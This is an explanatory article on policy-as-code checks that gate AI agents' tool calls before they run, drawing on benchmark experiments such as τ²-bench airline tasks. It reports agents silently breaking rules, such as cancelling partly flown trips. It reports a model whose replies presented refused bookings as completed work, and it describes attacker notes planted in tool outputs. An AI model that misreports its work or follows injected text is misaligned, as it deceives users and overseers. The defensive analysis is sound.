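# Policy-as-Code for AI Workflows: Checking Actions Against Safety Rules Before They Run

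## What policy-as-code is and where it sits in an AI workflow

Policy-as-code means writing an organisation's rules in a language that a program can evaluate, instead of leaving them in a document for people to read and apply. Engineers first used it to control access to data and to stop unsafe changes to computer systems. More recently, researchers and companies have applied it to AI workflows, which are sequences of steps, some chosen by a large language model, that read data and act on other systems to complete a task. A separate program checks each action the model proposes against the rules, and the action runs only if it passes. When this works, every action that runs obeys the encoded rules. This property, called conformance, does not guarantee a safe outcome.

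### A rule that the tool does not check

A small, well-documented example is the airline customer service test in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), where one language model plays the airline's agent and another plays the customer. The agent works on a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six tools that read the database and six that change it. Its instructions include a written policy. If the customer has already flown any part of a reservation, the agent cannot cancel it and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise, it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if the customer has insurance that covers the reason given.

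The policy document also warns that the booking system does not check any of these conditions, so the agent must check them before it calls the cancellation tool. If a customer who has flown the outbound leg asks to cancel the rest and the model overlooks the rule, the tool still finds the reservation, marks it as cancelled and reports success.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such tools policy-permissive and measures how often mistakes pass through them unnoticed. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the airline agent, 78% of failed runs ended with a wrong database and no error from any tool. That figure includes any such runs in which the agent broke no rule, so it is best read as an upper limit on silent rule-breaking. By contrast, the retail tools in the same benchmark themselves check that an order is still pending, and a forbidden cancellation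 produces an error and changes nothing.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, the source of the original airline tasks, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. An agent that obeyed the policy could lose marks for doing so. Reddy and colleagues used the corrected tasks from τ²-bench, so their numbers are more trustworthy than older results on the same domain.

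### The workflow loop and the places for a check

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The cycle in τ²-bench is typical. The harness sends the model its instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a cancellation function with a reservation number. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for its next step. The ordered record of calls, arguments and results is called the trace.

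Because the model only proposes actions and the harness executes them, each action in the cycle exists as data before it runs. The enforcement point is the part of the software that holds the action at this stage. It sends the proposed call to a policy engine, a program that checks the call against the encoded rules and returns a verdict. The enforcement point then runs or blocks the call according to that verdict.

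An organisation can also check earlier or later than this. Before deployment, it can test its rules on sample cases and decide which tools to give the model. An agent without a cancellation tool can't cancel a booking wrongly, but it also can't help a customer who booked two hours ago and is entitled to a refund. In some workflows, the model first writes a plan listing the intended steps and branches. A program can then check the whole plan, for instance for a payment with no approval before it. A check on each call has more current information, because it uses the actual arguments and the current database, but it doesn't cover the model's planned next steps.

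An auditor can review the trace and the database after the agent has acted. The τ²-bench scorer works at this stage, and for airline tasks it compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have produced. An airline has no such reference database for its real customers, and by the time an audit finds a wrongly cancelled booking, the seat may belong to someone else. Audits are still useful for finding rules that nobody thought to write.

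### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a separate checker is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The expert panel behind the report worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

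Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The commercial systems of the day did not meet them. One Honeywell operating system, with its supporting software, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and it suspended its own memory checks whenever its supervisor program worked on a user's behalf. Later writers call the requirement that no action escape the check "complete mediation". It is also hard to meet in AI workflows, where a model may have several routes to the same system.

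Anderson's list records only whether a user may read, change or run an object. The airline's rule also depends on facts about the booking. XACML, a standard that the industry body OASIS ratified in 2003, lets rules use such facts. They can refer to attributes of the person making the request, the resource, the action and the circumstances, such as the time of day. XACML also standardized the split between decision and enforcement. A "policy enforcement point" intercepts the request and queries a "policy decision point", which evaluates the rules and returns a decision for the enforcement point to carry out. Many applications can share one set of rules this way. The rules are XML documents, which are laborious to write and read.

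Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine from the mid-2010s, keeps the same split but doesn't use XML. According to its *Introduction*, an application sends the engine structured data, and the engine evaluates the data against rules written in Rego, a purpose-built language. Its example is a company with two rules: no server that the internet can reach may offer the insecure http protocol, and no server may offer telnet, an old remote-login protocol. Given a description of five servers and their connections, the engine works out which ones the internet can reach and returns the two that break the rules. The company wants to apply these rules both when a script sets up the servers and in periodic audits, and it can use the same Rego code for both.

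Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source in 2023, is deliberately limited to authorisation and has no loops. These limits make it easier for tools to prove properties of a whole set of rules, for example that no combination of them lets a contractor read payroll data.

Checking before execution became routine in cloud infrastructure. Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud systems, can produce a plan that lists every resource it would create, change or delete. A policy engine checks the plan, and a violation stops the change before Terraform applies it. Saving the plan also fixes which changes Terraform will make. The method needs adapting for AI workflows because a language model can depart from its own plan at any step unless the harness holds it to that plan.

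### What counts as policy-as-code

Four things together make up policy-as-code: rules in a formal language, a version history for those rules, tests, and a program outside the model that evaluates them. In simplified notation, the airline's rule about flown trips might look like this:

```
block cancel_reservation(id)
  when any segment of reservation(id) has been flown
  reason "Part of this trip has been flown. Transfer to a human agent."
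```

Version control lets the airline see who changed the rule, when and why, and restore the previous version if a new one blocks every cancellation. Tests are sample cases with known answers, such as a four-leg trip with one leg flown, which the rule must block. The tools for this are now ordinary software tools. Octopus' *Exploring Rego*, a handbook for the language, covers running tests, measuring how much of a rule set they exercise, and logging the engine's decisions.

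A programmer could get the same protection by putting the condition inside the cancellation tool, as the retail tools do. This is often the better choice when an organisation owns the tool and the rule applies only to that tool, and Reddy and colleagues regard a second check on top of the tool's own as redundant. A separate rule set makes more sense when someone else owns the tool, when one rule governs many tools, or when the compliance staff responsible for the rule do not edit the booking system's source code.

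The usual alternative today is an instruction in the prompt, which is how τ²-bench gives the agent the airline's policy. An instruction takes almost no effort to add and can express any rule that can be written in English, but the model may not apply it every time. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini completed 29.6% of airline runs correctly but only 8% of the tasks correctly on all five attempts, so one correct run is weak evidence that the next will be correct. When the rule book is large, the model may also fail to find the rule it needs. In a banking domain from a later revision of the benchmark, the policy is a collection of documents that the agent must search, according to documentation from the UK government's evaluation suite.

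Stronger models do better, though not perfectly. Reddy and colleagues placed four small checks, called gates, in front of the tools that change the database. The gates are a basic form of policy-as-code, written as short Python functions rather than in a dedicated policy language. When the agent was gpt-5.2, a much more capable model, the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, although some of those rejections may have been mistaken.

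Reddy and colleagues did not test a firmer prompt, so their experiment doesn't show whether one would have worked as well as the gates. They argue that prompting cannot help when the customer lies. In one task, as SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* summarises it, the customer claims to have booked that morning when the record shows the booking is 13 days old. On the smaller models, runs with the gates handled this task correctly 16 times out of 16, and runs without them at most once in 16. But the agent can read the same record as the gate, so an instruction to look up the booking time might improve the runs without gates, though the gate would still have the advantage of checking every time.

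Training moves the rules from the prompt into the model. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a training method that shortened prompts by up to 97.3% on its own benchmark and improved results on τ-bench. Shorter prompts save money for companies that would otherwise pay to process a long policy with every request. The drawback is that nobody can read the current cancellation rule in the trained model, or change one clause of it and be sure that the rest stayed the same.

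Output filters screen a model's text for problems such as abuse or private data, typically after the model has written its answer. They target a different kind of harm from policy-as-code. In the airline case, the agent does the damage in the database, and its final message may still be polite and harmless.

A second language model can also act as a judge, which reads the proposed action and the policy and assesses whether the action complies. The judge may run at the same enforcement point as a policy engine and block the same calls, but the two reach their decisions differently.

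### Symbolic and model-based checks

A symbolic check uses ordinary program logic and always gives the same verdict for the same input. A model-based check uses a language model or a trained classifier, and it can err in ways that are hard to predict. Anderson's requirements favour symbolic checks. If a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to analyse in 1972, a network with billions of numerical parameters is unlikely to be analysable. A model-based check also creates a security problem, because the model has to read text about the action, and the customer or an attacker may have written some of that text to influence the verdict. Such text cannot influence a rule that compares a date in the database with the current time.

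Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection by their gates with the benchmark's reference solutions. The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, none of which the reference solutions made. The baggage allowance gate rejected 42 calls, of which 40 were false blocks, meaning refusals of actions the rule was meant to allow. Someone had encoded the baggage policy badly, and the program applied the error consistently. A fault of this kind shows up in an audit and stays fixed once corrected, while a model-based judge's errors tend to be scattered and may change when its supplier updates the model.

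Designers still use model-based checks because many rules cannot be expressed as conditions on database fields. The airline's policy prohibits the agent from giving "subjective recommendations or comments", which no simple comparison of values can detect. Even for the cancellation rule, booking time, cabin class and flown segments are on record, but whether insurance covers a customer's reason for cancelling depends on what the customer wrote. A designer can have a model sort the reason into a category, then have a symbolic rule check that category along with the recorded facts. But the rule treats the category as fact, so if the model files a friend's birthday under "health", the engine will approve the cancellation.

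## How one proposed action is checked before it runs

When the airline's agent proposes a cancellation, the enforcement point holds the call, collects the facts the rules refer to and requests a decision from the policy engine. If the call is refused, the model usually gets another turn and can correct the call, request something from the customer or abandon the cancellation.

### Collecting the facts

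The call contains little more than a reservation number, so a checker must get the cabin class, booking time and flown segments from elsewhere. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that treats the model's call as untrusted and takes the facts from a fresh copy of the database records. It never counts text inside a tool's output as evidence, so if an attacker plants a note in an order record claiming that the customer has approved a payment, the note does not affect the check.

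The airline's policy requires the customer to say yes before the agent changes a booking. The customer's answer appears only in the conversation, not in any database, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts from the user's messages as well as from tool results, but never from the model's claims. LeanGuard relies on a separate confirmation screen. In its benchmark tests, a language model stood in for that screen, and an audit found that this model had wrongly produced some confirmations.

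In both systems, each confirmation can be used only once. Confirming one cancellation doesn't authorise a second, or a retry that the model starts by itself after an error. LeanGuard also records each approved call before the tool runs. If the connection drops during a refund, that record stops the agent from issuing the refund again before anyone knows whether the first one went through.

### The cancellation rule in Cedar

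*AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating Cedar rules, sums up the form of a rule. It has an effect, which is either `permit` or `forbid`, and a scope that names who is acting (the principal), the action and the thing acted on (the resource). Optional `when` and `unless` conditions can refer to attributes of these and to the context, meaning the circumstances of the request. The airline's cancellation policy then needs two rules:

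```
permit (principal, action == Action::"CancelReservation", resource)
when {
  context.minutesSinceBooking <= 1440 ||
  resource.cancelledByAirline ||
  resource.cabin == "business" ||
  (resource.hasInsurance && context.reasonCovered)
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"CancelReservation", resource)
when { resource.anySegmentFlown };
```

The double bar means "or", and 1,440 minutes are 24 hours. Here are two requests with the facts that the enforcement point has collected:

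| Fact | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes since booking | 180 | 28,800 |
| Cancelled by the airline | no | no |
| Cabin | economy | business |
| Insurance | no | no |
| Any segment flown | no | yes |
| `permit` rule | satisfied | satisfied |
| `forbid` rule | not satisfied | satisfied |
| Verdict | allow | deny |

The first customer booked three hours ago, which satisfies the `permit` rule. The second has a business-class ticket, which also satisfies it, but has already flown the outbound leg, which triggers the `forbid` rule. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request only if it satisfies at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule. Cedar therefore denies the second customer's request, regardless of the order of the rules in the file. An airline that adds a new `permit` rule for loyal customers can't accidentally let them cancel trips they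 have partly flown.

A third customer with an uninsured economy ticket, booked 13 days ago and not yet used, would also be refused. No `forbid` or `permit` rule applies to this booking, and Cedar denies by default, as *Cedar* (2024) explains. The same default blocks every tool without a `permit` rule, including harmless lookups.

Some designers instead allow actions by default. The rule set for a clinical agent in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) begins with a rule that permits everything, followed by `forbid` rules that block specific actions. This approach is easier to add to an agent that already works. But if a developer later gives the agent a dangerous new tool, the rules will allow its use until someone writes one that forbids it.

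The `forbid` rule above follows the airline's written policy but may not match what the airline wants. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had a model encode the same policy, then removed the rule against canceling flown trips because the benchmark's reference solutions contradicted it. Someone at the airline has to settle such conflicts between written policy and accepted practice, because an engine can't.

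### When the check itself breaks down

A check can crash, or a fact it needs can be missing. A fail-open design then lets the action run, and a fail-closed design blocks it. The gates that Reddy and colleagues placed in front of the airline tools fail open. If a gate raises an error, the harness records it and runs the call anyway, so that a bug in a gate doesn't stop legitimate work. LeanGuard fails closed. It has permits and forbids like Cedar, plus requirements, which are extra obligations such as the customer's confirmation, and it combines them like this:

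```
allow  if and only if  at least one applicable permit holds
                  and  every applicable requirement holds
                  and  no applicable forbid holds
                  and  no part of the evaluation raised an error
```

Cedar is fail-closed for one kind of rule and fail-open for the other. If a rule raises an error, *How We Built Cedar* explains, the engine ignores that rule and decides on the rest. Losing a `permit` rule can only lead to more refusals. Losing a `forbid` rule can let through the very action it was written to stop. Suppose the record for the second customer arrives without the field for flown segments. The `forbid` rule fails, the `permit` rule still sees a business-class ticket, and the cancellation goes ahead. A safer version of the rule demands positive evidence that the trip is unused:

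```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"CancelReservation", resource)
unless { resource has anySegmentFlown && !resource.anySegmentFlown };
```

Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their rule format: when a fact is missing, a prohibition silently lets the action through, while a precondition blocks it. They therefore favour preconditions when their software encodes confirmation and authorisation clauses.

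Failing closed has a drawback, but it was small in LeanGuard's tests on τ²-bench, where 72 of the 1,702 calls it stopped had run into faults in the software that supplies the facts. That seems acceptable for an irreversible action such as a refund or a cancellation. Failing open is also a security risk, because anyone who finds an input that crashes the check can bypass it. Neither concern matters much for a flight-status lookup, so a designer can reasonably choose differently for different tools.

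### Verdicts beyond allow and deny

One guardrail add-on for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has five possible outcomes: allow, log, warn, steer and deny. In its demonstration, a bank's agent emails monthly account summaries. When the model's draft contains a full account number, a steering rule returns instructions to mask all but the last four digits and round large amounts, and the model rewrites the draft. Two denying rules then inspect the call that sends the email and stop it if it contains credentials or internal system data. The demonstration comes from the product's promoters and includes no measurements. It does show why a designer might want both steering and denying rules, since a draft with too much detail is easy to fix but an email containing a password should never be sent.

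A refusal has to reach the model before the model answers the user. Zhang and colleagues tested a gate on simulated procurement projects, using Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model. When the gate reported a refused booking only on the next turn, the model's replies presented 70 of 86 refused bookings as completed work. When the gate reported the refusal within the same turn, the replies presented none of the 89 refused bookings as completed.

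The content of a denial message matters too. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Across five Qwen models, the more detailed denials cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, mostly because agents repeated fewer attempts. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, which is still low, although many denied actions had no permissible version.

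The enforcement point can also pause and ask a person to approve the action, which suits actions that are acceptable in some circumstances the rules can't capture. However, people may not review these requests carefully.

Finally, the checker can substitute a different action. LeanGuard searches for a small edit that would make a denied call permissible and formally proves that the policy allows the edited call. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded denials and found an edit for 88 of the 252 caused by a wrong argument, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the edits during the tests, so the edits' effect on real tasks is unknown. A permissible edit may also differ from what the customer wanted, so a customer who asked for a refund to a gift card should probably hear about the change before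 the refund is sent.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, built several of these verdicts into a small rule language. Each rule has three clauses. `trigger` names the event that activates the rule, such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. `check` lists conditions, all of which must hold for the rule to apply. `enforce` says what happens next: stop, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the language model examine its own plan. Their introductory example concerns a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob:

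```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Just before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the agent must ask the user. Bob is the user's son, so this payment goes through. A payment to a new employee called Bob would need the user's approval, provided the condition checks the account and not just the name. Someone has to write that condition as a Python function, which is most of the difficulty in creating the rule. AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule.

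Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. The first used 750 risky instructions for a coding agent, in 25 categories such as copying sensitive files. According to the counts in the paper, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules caught 333 of the programs, or 79%. The rules caught nothing in two categories, where inspection showed that the generated code did not contain the intended fault. Leaving those two out raises the figure to 91%, in line with the "over 90%" in the paper's abstract. Human reviewers then judged 58 of the 333 caught programs harmless and let them run. A rule that stopped programs without human review would have blocked those 58 by mistake.

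The second setting was a household robot. Without rules, it completed between 15% and 79% of the hazardous tasks in nine of ten categories, such as breaking objects or starting fires, but it completed none with rules in place. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of safe targets such as houseplants, prevented 96 hazardous scenarios. Success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In the third setting, a self-driving system that had broken the law in eight scenarios obeyed it in every run of them with rules. A car in traffic can't just do nothing, so these rules adjust its driving, for instance by increasing the following distance when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead.

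These perfect scores show that the language can express rules for known hazards. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding and robot rules from descriptions of the risks, and they took the driving rules from the earlier project that supplied the scenarios. The scores therefore don't show how well the rules would handle a hazard that nobody had described.

The checks were fast. Reading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for code, in runs that lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, in runs that lasted 9.82 seconds. Asking a person or a language model takes much longer.

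Rules written by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, did worse, catching 87.26% of risky code and preventing five of the eight driving violations. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% precision (the share of the rules' interventions that were justified) and 70.96% recall (the share of hazards they caught). Elsewhere it describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, which would be recall, so the robot result is hard to interpret. One generated rule mistakenly banned all pouring, including onto houseplants, and another enforced the bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane.

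### The gate experiment

AgentSpec's tests mostly measured whether rules stop bad actions. In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues asked whether rules also help an agent finish its task. Their rules, called gates, are functions that take the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and return either "allow" or "reject". The harness runs the gates in order, and the first to reject a call returns its reason to the model in place of the tool's result. The four gates cover cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not yet read.

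In 250 runs on the 50 airline tasks, the gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with 750 new runs per condition gave almost the same result, with the rate rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

The improvement appeared mainly in the tasks where a gate rejected something, as expected if the gates caused it. In those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. With gpt-5.2, overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain begins at 0.4 points. Three tasks got worse with gpt-5.2 after a gate rejected something.

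Reddy and colleagues used the benchmark's reference solutions to estimate each gate's precision, the share of its rejections that were correct. They included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that they left out of the main experiment. They also removed each gate in turn from the set of five:

| Gate | Calls rejected | Precision | Change in success when removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
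| Cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, compared with a total gain of 12, so the evidence for their claim is largely the gate's many correct rejections. Even a precise gate may not raise success. The passenger-count gate made no mistakes, yet success was higher without it. That may be chance, or the agent may have failed to find another way forward after a correct rejection. In one task, the agent got the same rejection repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

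This measure of precision is also somewhat generous. A reference solution shows one correct way to do a task, so a rejected call that is missing from it may have been allowed but unnecessary. Yu and colleagues instead compared refusals against a second set of rules, written by hand. This second set agreed with all 228 refusals by their airline rules and 153 of 159 by their retail rules, though both sets encode the same document and could share a misreading of it.

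Two negative controls tested the explanation that gates work by catching violations the tools would let through. The first was the benchmark's retail domain, where the tools already check many of the rules. Success there fell from 40 of 64 runs without gates to 37 of 64 with them, a difference within chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug in their gates, which blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. The second control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly. A gate that checked whether the requested function existed never fired in 200 cases, so the difference between 52.5% success without it and 51.0% with it gives a rough idea of the noise in such comparisons.

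Both controls fit the explanation, but the retail test was small and the positive result comes from one domain. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks chosen for their many violations, so the choice of tasks can greatly change the result.

### Does blocking lower task success?

A natural objection to all of this is that an agent that can't act can't finish its work. Several later experiments bear on the question:

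| Experiment | Agent and tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini, airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-5.2, airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, airline | 39% | 54% |
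| Sankar and colleagues | five Qwen models, three domains | 72.7% | 70.9% |

The airline gains are consistent across three research groups, but Yu and colleagues' gain is statistically significant only when they count tasks completed on two, three or four attempts in a row. Their retail result and the result in the last row could be due to chance. However, the Qwen models fell to 68.9% when denials came without explanations, and that loss is statistically significant.

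Much of the difference probably comes from how often the agents broke the rules when unguarded. In the airline tests by Yu and colleagues, 66.3% of the unguarded agent's changes to the database violated a rule, or 36.8% if one yes from the customer could cover several announced changes. Sankar and colleagues found forbidden changes in only 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs, so their checks had few to prevent, but every unnecessary refusal could still make a run fail. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B rarely attempted a forbidden change on the airline tasks, and the gate that helped the larger model made no difference to it.

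A run can also be marked successful even though it broke a rule. In Yu and colleagues' retail tests without checks, the benchmark marked 239 runs as successful, but 52 of them included a violation. With the checks, the share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. That gain almost disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes, but even then the checks did not lower the share.

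The objection is right when the rules are too strict for the job. On a security benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while in telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, it stayed at about 75%. Yu and colleagues report losses of up to 76 points on another security benchmark. Most of the loss came from legitimate tasks in which the agent had to act on a recipient or other target it had found by reading, for example in a file. An attacker's instructions also reach the agent through what it reads.

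A correct refusal can also leave the task unfinished. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes one such case, in which an agent was blocked when it was about to combine database tables after an incomplete access check. Guidance towards a permitted alternative helped, though much more for some models than for others. A plan checked in advance could serve the same purpose.

False blocks do the most damage when the gate relies on a model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate on a benchmark in which the agent must recognise from free text when a task is due. A language model made that judgement for the gate, which blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of them wrongly. Qwen3.6-35B scored 55% with this gate and 63% without it.

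All of these results come from models weaker than the best now available. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024 and gpt-5.2 in late 2025, and the later experiments used mostly small or mid-sized open models. If newer models break fewer rules, gates will have fewer failed tasks to correct, and a gate like the one for baggage will do more harm than good. The value of a precise gate would then depend on how serious the rare violations it stops are, which an average success rate barely reflects.

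## Which safety rules can be written as code

A program can enforce a rule if it can tell from the proposed action, the recorded state and the trace whether the action would break the rule. It can enforce the airline's rule about flown trips because the database records which segments have been flown, but it can't enforce the airline's ban on "subjective recommendations" because the database doesn't record whether a sentence is subjective.

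When building an in-car assistant, Matveev (2026) used a similar test in *Policy as Code*, asking of each rule, "is it deterministic given grounded facts?" Rules that passed went into the tool's code, and rules that required interpreting the driver's request stayed in the prompt. The assistant was an entry for the benchmark in *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), where an agent controls a simulated car with 58 tools under 19 policies.

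In clear cases, it is easy to tell whether code can check a rule. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) contrasts a duty to keep logs for 24 months, which a few lines of code can check, with a requirement that a disclosure be "adequate", which no code can settle. Four models from three labs agreed almost perfectly on unambiguous rules like these, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, the paper recommends writing the check and testing it instead of trusting a model's label. A good check reads only fields that the agent cannot write. Its result changes when those fields change, but not when the record is only reworded.

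Other rules can be written as code only after editing, or only in part. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a fuzzy rule, which a company could replace with a deadline stated in minutes. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, describe a harder case from their own CAR-bench entry. Their code can check that the agent asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. If the driver says "open the window", no recorded information determines whether the request is clear enough to act on.

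Whether a rule can be written as code also depends on what the system records. If the airline's customers had to pick their reason for cancelling from a list, a program could check without a model whether insurance covers that reason, although some customers might pick a false reason.

### Kinds of rule

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, lists six types of symbolic check. The table divides them into slightly narrower groups by the kind of rule they enforce.

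| Kind of rule | Example | What the program reads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act on what | Customers may cancel only their own tickets | Customer's ID, ticket's owner | Hong and colleagues |
| Argument values | The window must be one the tool recognises, so "FRONT" fails | The call, the list of valid values | Bouchekir and colleagues |
| Message format | The model must return a valid tool call or a message to the user | The model's output | Hong and colleagues |
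| Stored data | High beams stay off while the fog lights are on | State of the lights | Matveev |
| Spending and rates | Refunds above $50 need approval | Amount, any approval | Hong and colleagues |
| Confirmation | Opening a window beyond 25% with the air conditioning on needs a "yes" | The call, state of the car, conversation | Bouchekir and colleagues |
| Fixed response | After a cancellation, the customer sees a prewritten summary | Result of the cancellation | Hong and colleagues |
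| Order | No other tool runs until the customer has logged in | The trace | Hong and colleagues |
| Data flow | Other passengers' details never reach the agent | Where each piece of data came from | Hong and colleagues |

Rules about order and data flow need a checker that tracks earlier steps, which is harder to build. Most of the others need only a comparison or two, but the program has to compare the right things. The airline's cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, so Hong and colleagues added the customer's ID to the call and had the program compare it with the ticket's owner. But the model supplies that ID, so a model that has looked up a stranger's ticket could copy the owner's ID from the record and pass the check. Taking the ID from the customer's login would be safer, because the model can't change it.

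Limits on argument values are often lists. Yu and colleagues mention a rule that money may go only to known counterparties, which a program can enforce by looking up the recipient. A cap on each payment is usually not enough to limit spending, since an agent could get around a $50 cap with ten refunds of $49. A rate limit adds up the earlier calls in the trace, or in the company's accounts if a customer could avoid the limit by starting a new conversation.

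The wording of a spending rule can also remove the need for judgement. Payhawk's AI travel agent can change a flight without approval if the change costs nothing extra. Any added cost needs approval, even if the trip stays within budget. A program can apply this rule by comparing two prices, but it couldn't apply a rule that required approval for "unreasonable" costs.

Some rules require an action instead of prohibiting one. Under one CAR-bench rule, an assistant that turns on the air conditioning must also close every window that is more than 20% open. Bouchekir and colleagues' program works out the car's state after the proposed actions. With the windows at 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, it sends the draft back to the model with two calls to add, which close the driver's and passenger's windows. If the model had also proposed opening all four windows to 50%, the program would have required it to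 close all four.

Confirmation is common enough that some policy languages have a built-in term for it. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), policy writers express it as `userAllows` with the name of a function, and a compiler turns the rule into Rego. Matveev's assistant stores the exact call while it waits for the driver's answer and then runs that call, so the model cannot change the arguments after the driver agrees.

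A fixed response can be a whole message or part of one. When a policy requires a notice, such as a mention of toll roads, Matveev's program adds it only if the model left it out. The driver always gets the notice, and the model can still word the rest of the reply to suit the question.

### Most benchmarks have no checkable rules

To see which rules researchers test agents against, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of tool-using agents. They started with 413 papers from a keyword search, used a language model to discard those that did not propose a benchmark, and read the remaining 301 themselves.

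Of the 80 benchmarks reviewed, 49 gave the agent no safety or security rules. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the important words. Together these make up 85% of the total. Only five had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, and two had verifiable rules for particular tasks. The other five were unclear.

Unwritten rules can be inconsistent. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer qualifies "considering recent discussions". In another, it should answer almost the same question, worded "after assessing recent discussions". Hong and colleagues could not find a rule that fits both tasks.

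A benchmark can have good reason to omit a written rule. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the review, tests whether an agent refuses to help forge a passport without being told to refuse, so including the rule would undermine the test. But a good score on such a test is weak evidence that an agent will follow a company's refund policy. Benchmarks also reflect researchers' interests, so the 85% can't be used to estimate how many companies lack precise rules.

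Only five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a narrow job, such as customer service, had verifiable rules for the whole agent, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents did. Rules are easier to list in advance when the tasks and tools are fixed.

### How many written rules a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues then went through three policies sentence by sentence: the airline policy from τ²-bench, the in-car policy from CAR-bench, and one they had language models write for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records and has no safety policy of its own. They set aside sentences that only gave information, such as what a customer's profile contains, and requirements that the agent's behaviour could not fulfil. That removed 69 of the 120 airline sentences.

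| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by a program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

About two-thirds of the 93 enforceable requirements need only a check on the call before the tool runs, like the check on a ticket's owner. Only five need rules about order or data flow, and all five are in the medical policy. Much research on agent safety concerns these more elaborate methods, and Hong and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected simple checks that would prevent many errors.

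The 74% figure describes policies that were already fairly precise. Hong and colleagues chose the airline and in-car policies because they had verifiable rules, and they asked the model for verifiable rules when it wrote the medical one. The figure might be much lower for a typical company's rule book, which uses words like "adequate" and "reasonable".

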